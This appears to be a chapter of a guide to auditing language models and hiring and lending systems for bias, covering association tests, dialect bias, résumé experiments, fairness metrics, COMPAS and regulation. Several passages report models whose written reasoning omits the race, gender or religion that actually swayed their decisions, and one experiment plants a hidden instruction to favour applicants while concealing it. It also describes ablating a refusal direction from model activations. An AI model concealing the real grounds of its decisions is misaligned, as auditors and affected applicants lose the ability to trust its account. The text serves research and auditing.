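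Like WEAT's effect size, the score doesn't measure how strong an association is. Because the test forces a choice, a model that only slightly prefers "black" after each negative word could still pair it with all eight. "Black" and "white" also have associations as colours. The models showed less bias against names of African origin than against the word "black", so these colour associations may explain part of the result, but not all of it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used words without that ambiguity. The seven models it tested showed no bias when asked directly, but in English and Spanish they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

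To test whether such associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of Julia and Ben and then recommend which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another task, it recommended which of two candidates, one Black and one White, should get a secretarial job and which should get an executive job. GPT-4 tended to follow the stereotype in both tasks. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

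An auditor would probably find a weaker link in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so the list it had just written could have influenced its decision.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the association test on newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study.

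| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares GPT-4.1 with o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole fall. The Claude row compares Opus 4.1 with its reasoning off and on, but the association may have remained even there. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning did not reduce those associations in the same way. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets some models recognise and avoid a social stereotype. An auditor should therefore test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have.

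### Dialect in place of a stated race

A model may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but dialect is a less obvious cue. In the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, researchers play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They showed the models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, and compared the traits and jobs that the models linked to the writers. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart "I am so happy when I wake up". Some pairs had the same meaning, while others also differed in content, as real writing by different people does.

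The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when it contained only text in African American English. Three of the older models' top five adjectives, "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951.

The models also matched the writers to 84 occupations. They were less likely to link speakers of African American English to jobs in general, and least likely to link them to jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately noisy text indicated that the models were not simply penalizing all nonstandard writing.

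Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models showed more bias when they rated the writers of equivalent tweets side by side than when they rated them separately. Bai and colleagues had also found less bias when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. An auditor who submits applications one at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other.

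Part of the cause may be how developers prepare training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, also tend to rate the dialect lower.

### Refusals and neutral answers

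GPT-4's 98% on BBQ also shows how neutral answers can hide a preference. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, give BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions as

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1)

The second part measures how far the model's definite answers lean towards or against the stereotype, from −1 to 1. A model that correctly answers "not enough information" 98% of the time cannot score above 0.02, even if every other answer follows the stereotype. The score is a reasonable measure of how often the model stereotypes people in this test, but a poor guide to what it would do in a task where it had to choose.

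*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-weight models for learned bias. Each question listed ten groups from one category, such as ten nationalities, and asked which was most likely to fit a role, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. Combining 30 roles, 16 categories and 10 wordings gave 4,800 questions. Many of the models refused most of them, and Qwen-14B gave a usable answer to only 13%.

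The researchers then suppressed refusals by removing a direction from the models' activations. They had found this direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests that did not mention social groups. Qwen-14B now answered 94% of the questions, although a question counted as answered if any of several attempts succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B chose "American" as the strong job candidate about 91% of the time and "Black" as the likely reoffender about 56% of the time, whereas an even split among ten groups would give each one 10%.

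Himelstein and his colleagues argue that the refusals had concealed these preferences and that removing the refusals added no new bias. As a check, they ran BBQ on Llama before and after the edit and found similar bias scores. But the edit had little effect on that test, where refusals fell only from 73% to 69%. An even split is also a questionable standard, since no nationality is the right answer to the question about job candidates. As with steering in the mortgage study, the results come from an altered model, so they don't show whether the preference affects anything the unaltered model does.

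An auditor with only query access cannot repeat this experiment, but can at least report refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 questions, favours group A in 80 answers and favours group B in 20. The gap between the groups is six percentage points across all the questions, but the model favoured A in 80% of the questions it answered.

### Résumés with realistic details

A model can also look unbiased because the test is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates, using real résumés with names changed to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results over the four instructions. In this simple form, which followed earlier research, the four open-weight models'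 interview rates differed by less than two percentage points between races.

Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompt, as a real recruiter might. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points across all the tests, and 15 with some individual instructions.

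All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those phrases. The pattern also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

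Better evidence came from editing the open-weight models' activations. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. If h is an activation, u one of these directions scaled to length 1, and b the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the edited activation is

h − (h · u − b) u

This moves every candidate to the midpoint between the groups' averages, whereas erasing the direction would move everyone to zero. If the averages are 9 and 11, the midpoint of 10 is within the model's usual range, while zero may be far outside it. That could explain why erasing the directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

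The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text. The gaps fell below one point in most tests and below 2.5 in all, including those with colleges. Since the direction came from explicit signals of race in unrelated text, the college effect probably depended largely on race. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The hiring experiment is close to the one missing from the mortgage study, and both studies included Gemma-3-12B. The model's mortgage decisions showed no significant racial gap, but its hiring decisions in the realistic setting depended on a direction associated with race. The hiring tests were still simulations that covered only two races and two genders, and they usually lacked a detailed job description.

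### Searching for influences nobody thought of

All these tests begin with someone choosing what to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice. They looked for anything in an application that changes a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. Their search requires only query access and works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes concepts that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion. It does not see any of the audited model's answers.
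2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or reverses it. A third model rejects concepts whose versions differ in too many other ways.
3. The audited model decides on the original applications. The search drops any concept that it already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The audited model decides on both versions of each application, starting with a few hundred applications and adding more in stages. McNemar's test shows whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction.
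5. The search also drops concepts that the model cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs, and reports those that remain and pass the test.

Testing many concepts can produce false positives. If none of 100 concepts had any effect, about five would still have p-values below 0.05. To correct for this, Arcuschin and his colleagues divided 0.05 by the number of concepts, which gives a threshold of 0.0005 for 100 concepts. They also set a stricter threshold at the early stages, because checking the results repeatedly makes false positives more likely, and they stopped testing concepts that were unlikely to reach significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the queries.

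They ran the search on seven models and three tasks: choosing software engineers to interview, approving loans and admitting university students.

| Task | Favoured women | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other unstated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish ability (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 models | 2 models | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
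| Admissions | 3 models | 4 models | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. None of the unstated gender or racial effects favoured men or the racial majority. About a third of the 95% confidence intervals included zero, but this is less of a concern because the method used to calculate them ignores the pairing, the same mistake that hid the effect of the name in the lender's audit.

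As a further check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The search found 85% of these planted biases. However, the researchers had told the model to "always" approve some applicants and reject others, and a bias of three points is much harder to find.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it judged the applicant's debts too serious to overlook in one version but outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed, below the 30% threshold.

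The model counts as citing a concept if it uses the concept as a reason or dismisses it as irrelevant, but not if it merely repeats it. GPT-5-mini judges this, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Most concepts have either high or low citation rates, so a slightly different citation-rate threshold would not change much.

A bigger problem is that some decisions change by chance. The models ran at a setting that makes their responses vary, and they answered each version only once. A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs is a net difference of about 93 pairs. The reported p-value implies roughly 355 discordant pairs, in which the two versions got different decisions, with about 224 favouring the minority religion and 131 favouring the majority. If chance accounted for 131 in each direction, religion changed only about 93 decisions. Claude cited religion in about 44 of the 355. If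 all 44 were among the 93, it cited religion in nearly half of the decisions that religion changed. This is the extreme case, but it shows that a low citation rate doesn't prove that the model usually conceals the influence. Submitting each version several times would improve the estimate.

The rewritten applications can also differ in more than the intended concept. In one example about formality, the casual applicant wanted a loan to "take a nice vacation, just relax", while the formal one wanted a "much-needed" holiday with family, which is also a better reason for the trip. In the Spanish example, the rewriter added experience translating documents as well as knowledge of Spanish. The automatic quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts, but its ratings were within one point of human ratings only 80% of the time, so some flawed versions probably survived.

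The wording can change the measured effect even when the concept stays the same. For one version of the gender concept, three fresh sets of rewritten résumés gave effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points in Gemma 3 12B. For comparison, willingness to relocate had an effect of 2.2 to 3.1 points. The search is also limited to influences that a person or model has proposed.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

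If models' written reasoning reliably gave the real reasons for their decisions, an auditor could read it and skip most of these experiments. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three models for mentions of race or gender in settings where their decisions were biased, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never gave either as a factor. Chance can't explain this result in the way it might explain a 12.4% citation rate, because even if some of the 63 decisions changed at random, the reasoning omitted the influence of the names on any decisions they did change.

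Rajwal and colleagues compared the reasoning and answers of five models on BBQ. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. Because another language model judged which reasoning was biased, errors in its judgements could have weakened the correlation. The reasoning does seem to affect the answer, though. When the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers.

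Mentioning a group doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models Arcuschin and colleagues tested. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in loans it described the background as irrelevant. The search looked for unstated effects, so it dropped many concepts that Grok mentioned. Grok's shorter list of unstated effects therefore doesn't mean that its decisions were less biased. An auditor who wants to know whether race affects Grok's decisions has to compare its decisions for applicants of different races.

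### What a difference in behaviour proves

If the net shift is larger than chance would explain, the changed detail influenced the decisions, but this finding applies only to the model, prompt and applications tested. Adding a few paragraphs can create a gap where there was none, as happened with the company descriptions.

Outputs alone also can't show what caused the shift inside the model. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for lower-status jobs, while GPT-4o, when given Meta's details, interviewed Black candidates more often than White ones. The models and tasks differ, but an auditor who relied on the first result would have predicted the wrong direction for the second. Training against discrimination might have overcorrected an older association, or the models might be reacting to the instruction not to discriminate.

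A shift in a model's decisions does not show that anyone was treated wrongly, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the search. Spanish is useful in a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but the software job in their test did not require it. Marking down a loan application for bad grammar is harder to defend because it could disadvantage immigrants with good credit. Religion has no evident connection to whether someone will repay a loan, so Claude's preference based on religion is objectionable even though it favoured minorities.

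## Measuring fairness across groups

A lending model that ignores names will pass a matched-pair test, but it may still approve far fewer applicants from group B than from group A, perhaps because group B earns less. Group fairness measures compare outcomes for real applicants across groups. Each measure uses a different definition of fair treatment, and a system can rarely satisfy all of them when the groups' base rates differ.

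### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure is the selection rate:

s = people selected / people who applied

A standard of equal selection rates requires s to be the same for every group. It protects each group's share of the loans or jobs, whatever the reason for a gap. An auditor can check it using only the decisions and each applicant's group. The standard doesn't measure whether the decisions were right, so a lender could meet it by choosing carefully among group A's applicants and at random among group B's.

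The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a company interviews 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

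Small samples can produce low ratios by luck, so auditors usually add a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the following figure is at least 1.96 in size, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time:

z = (s_g − s_m) / √( q(1 − q)(1/n_g + 1/n_m) )

Here g is the group being compared, m is the most-selected group, each n is a group's number of applicants, and q is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 40% of another, for a ratio of 0.67. With 40 applicants in each group, the absolute value of z is 1.79 and the test finds no adverse impact. With 50 in each, the value is 2.00 and the test does find adverse impact. Large samples have the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be significant.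 Selection rates of 50% and 48% in groups of 10,000 applicants differ significantly, although their ratio of 0.96 is well above the limit.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a landlord accepts 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another, the impact ratio for acceptances is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

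### Error rates and predictive value

Other measures take account of whether the decisions were right. They use the four results introduced earlier for the lender, where "positive" means that the applicant gets the loan:

- False negative rate: FNR = false negatives / everyone who would repay
- False positive rate: FPR = false positives / everyone who would default
- Positive predictive value: PPV = true positives / everyone approved

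Equal error rates require FNR and FPR each to be the same across groups. Equal predictive value requires the same of PPV.

| Standard | What it protects | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Each group's share of the loans | Decisions and group membership |
| Equal error rates | A creditworthy person's chance of approval, whatever their group | The same, plus outcomes for everyone, including those refused |
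| Equal predictive value | The meaning of an approval, which should signal the same chance of repayment in every group | The same, plus outcomes for those approved |

The last column explains much of current auditing practice. A lender can compute PPV from its own loan book but has to estimate both error rates. Employers have less reliable data, because even their records of the people they hired often consist of supervisors' ratings, which may be unfair. The measure that matters most to a wrongly refused applicant is therefore among the hardest to calculate. Regulators usually ask for selection rates, which require no outcome data.

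Equal predictive value also needs careful interpretation. If approved borrowers from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender may have held B to a stricter standard and rejected people it would have approved in A. The gap can be misread as favouritism towards B, because B's approved borrowers are the better customers.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group that would repay. In a group of N people, pN would repay and (1 − p)N would default. The lender approves all but a fraction FNR of those who would repay, so

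true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

A fraction PPV of the approved borrowers repay and the rest default, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

false positives = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR) × pN

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, the last two factors are also the same, so any difference in p produces a difference in FPR. Suppose the lender has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A would repay and only a fifth of group B would.

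| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A would-be defaulter in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. The lender could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by approving another 120 of its would-be defaulters, but then only half of group B's approved borrowers would repay. Equal selection rates would require approving 500 people in group B. Only 200 people in that group would repay, so the share of its approved borrowers who repay (PPV) could not exceed 0.4.

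The derivation does not assume that an algorithm makes the decisions, so it applies equally to a loan officer who decides by intuition. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if the lender never approves a defaulter, because PPV is then 1 and FPR is zero in both groups. Even without perfect approvals, better predictions reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the false positive rates in the example would be about 0.04 and 0.01, a gap of three percentage points instead of fifteen.

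### The COMPAS dispute

This result became well known through an argument about American courts. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again, and judges have used it when deciding on bail and sentences. *Machine Bias*, by ProPublica journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. A "positive" here is a defendant flagged as risky, so a false positive harms that defendant, unlike in the lending example.

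| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the program was biased against Black people. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), who worked for the program's maker, Northpointe, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* with figures like those in the last row. They argued that a flag meant roughly the same thing for a Black defendant as for a White one, which is what a judge needs from it.

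Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2016) published the identity above in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which showed that a program with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates of some kind when base rates differ. If both groups in Broward had a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37, roughly the figures for all defendants together, the identity would give false positive rates of 43% and 26%. The difference in base rates alone would then produce about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found.

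Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend, a, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who don't, b. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate:

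p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

which rearranges to

b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a)

Two groups with different base rates can share the same a and b only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means the scores predict every case perfectly.

### Replies to the result

Some researchers respond that unequal error rates are not good evidence of unfairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the system treats people. Suppose everyone has either an 80% or a 20% risk of reoffending, and a court's risk scores are exactly right. Group A has 500 high-risk people out of 1,000, and group B has 100 out of 1,000. The court flags all the high-risk people and no one else. Of the people who would not reoffend, it flags 20% in group A and under 3% in group B, even though it treats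 any two people with the same risk alike. Hedden (2021) makes a similar case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example of people holding coins of known bias, and concludes that calibration is the only standard criterion that fairness could require.

The argument is convincing if the scores track actual risk. But COMPAS was judged against new arrests and charges, which are an imperfect record of crime. If 40% of each group commits another offence, but the police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%. A score that predicted arrests accurately would rate the first group as riskier, and an auditor who checked it against arrests would find nothing wrong. Tests of equal predictive value and equal error rates are both only as reliable as the outcome data they use.

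Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the Broward data also included some reoffenders whom ProPublica's own two-year cutoff should have excluded. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, so ProPublica's central comparison still holds. The base rates in the table above, however, are too high.

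A court or lender can also give up one of the standards deliberately. It could equalise error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat people with the same score differently. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. The mathematics doesn't determine which standard to give up. In bail decisions, where a false positive can put someone in jail, there is a good case for caring about error rates even though they depend partly on base rates. An auditor should at least report the base rates and all the measures the data allow, so that nobody can present a single favourable figure as the overall result.

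### How pooling hides disparity

Even a simple impact ratio can mislead if the auditor combines decisions that should be analyzed separately. Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

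Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a z of about 2.8, although the pooled figures show perfect equality. An applicant from group A is still at a disadvantage when applying for the first job.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, both groups might have an 80% chance at an easy job and a 20% chance at a hard one. If four-fifths of group A apply for the easy job and four-fifths of group B apply for the hard one, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) describes a real case at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

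### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues tested how much pooling matters in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. Under its agreement with the researchers, the company could not edit or veto their work.

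Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so a person was unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend.

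Pooled together, the results pass the four-fifths rule easily:

| Group | Selection rate | Pooled impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Researchers from the vendor had already published the same finding. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants from the group. Because they were testing hundreds of positions, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among failing positions to 5%.

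Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) had adverse impact against them. Without the correction, the number would be 136. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions had adverse impact, and these received 115,317 (14.74%) of their applications. In all, 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

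Many of the affected applications succeeded, and race was not the reason for every rejection. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone through. That is about 29% of the Black applications to those positions and 25% of the Asian ones.

Combining positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of this. Only architecture and engineering still fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The vendor says it adjusts every model before release to avoid adverse impact, and outside researchers it funded found such a constraint in the seven models they inspected. The people who applied for a job may have differed from those on whom the vendor tested the model, which could explain why adverse impact still appeared. If so, an audit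 before release cannot replace one that uses real applicants.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their counts too low, since they had to leave out positions with few identified applicants. People who report their race may also differ from those who don't. The researchers applied an American legal test to a worldwide pool in which London was the most common city, and they had no measure of how well the games predicted job performance. Under US law, an employer can defend a practice that has adverse impact by showing that the job requires it, so the results justify an investigation but do not prove that any employer broke the law.

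When an auditor tests each position separately, small positions rarely have enough applicants for a reliable test. The auditor can report both the separate and the combined figures, and say how many positions were too small to assess.

### Rejection by many employers

When hundreds of employers use one vendor, an applicant can be judged in much the same way each time they apply. The vendor reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. An applicant would get the same score at each company that shared a model. Few people applied to two such employers, but different models also often agreed.

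Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many people would get no recommendation if each position's rejection rate stayed the same but its decisions were independent of the others. As a rough guide, four independent decisions that each rejected 41.8% of people would leave about 3% with no recommendation. The observed rate was higher than the calculated rate for every number of applications.

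Bommasani and colleagues compared their result with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

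The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, even recruiters who decide independently would tend to reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to put the same applicants through several vendors' systems.

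At the researchers' request, the vendor ran a random sample of applicants through its models, producing results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

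*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that rejection by one firm under a shared algorithm means rejection by all. If every firm uses the same ranking and hires the best candidate still available, lower-ranked candidates move up as others take jobs. This is a fair point about firms that hire from a ranked list, but it applies less to a fixed cutoff like the one in the study, because a score of 0.45 stays below 0.5 however many other people find work. The paper also acknowledges that a single algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it, which is a reason to audit a dominant vendor more closely than a small one.

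### What the law makes auditors compute

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit of impact ratios by sex and race. It sets no minimum ratio, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from several employers. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines run up to $1,500 per violation, but enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 problems among the same companies.

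The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but does not prescribe a specific fairness measure. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software, so companies need to check which date now applies.

US federal agencies have turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department called the 1978 guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The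 Civil Rights Act of 1964 still allows disparate-impact claims. The commission also voted to stop collecting large employers' yearly figures on workers' race and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), so outsiders will have less data.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that its tools came from two developers and that each customer configures them differently. The court too must therefore decide which decisions to group together. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

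## Judging whether one decision was fair

Group averages don't show whether one applicant's refusal was fair. A firm can interview equal shares of two groups while picking the best applicants from group A and the weakest from group B, which gives the best applicants in group B good reason to complain. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the firm can later use the poor interviews to justify not interviewing people from group B. This can also happen without any intent to discriminate. If one group steers its most talented students into engineering and the other steers them into finance, a firm that recruits only from finance will get the weakest of the first group and the best of the second, even if it interviews both at equal rates.

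An unequal average is equally weak evidence about any one person. In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, about 29% of Black applicants' applications to the affected positions would have been recommended instead of rejected if selection rates had been equal, but the figures don't show which applications those were.

Two formal standards of fairness apply to individuals. One compares the decision an applicant received with the decisions similar people received, and the other compares it with the decision she would have received if she belonged to another group.

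### Similar treatment of similar people

Dwork and colleagues start from a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan. This distance, d(x, y), runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. M(x) is the set of chances that the system gives person x of each outcome. The standard requires, for every pair of people,

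D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the difference between the two sets of chances. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the gap between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

A lender with a fixed threshold of 60 will usually fail this test. Applicants who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike, but one has no chance of getting the loan and the other is certain to get it. To pass, the lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with the score, which means deciding borderline cases partly by lottery. Giving everyone the same chance would also pass the test, but it would be useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the rule that suits it best from those that satisfy the inequality.

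Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee equal group averages. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, applied here to 1,000 people, 100 of them in a minority, the distance measure splits everyone into two clusters, roughly by credit score.

| | Minority (100) | Majority (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Stronger cluster | 10 | 810 |

A lender that offers better terms to the stronger cluster treats similar people alike, but 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority get the better offer, an impact ratio of 0.11. A hostile lender could make the weaker cluster's offer so unpleasant that nobody accepts it, which would drive away most of the minority and few others. Dwork and colleagues prove that when similar people are treated alike, the gap between two groups' average outcomes cannot exceed the average distance between their members, with people paired across the groups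 as closely as possible. Similar groups therefore get similar average outcomes.

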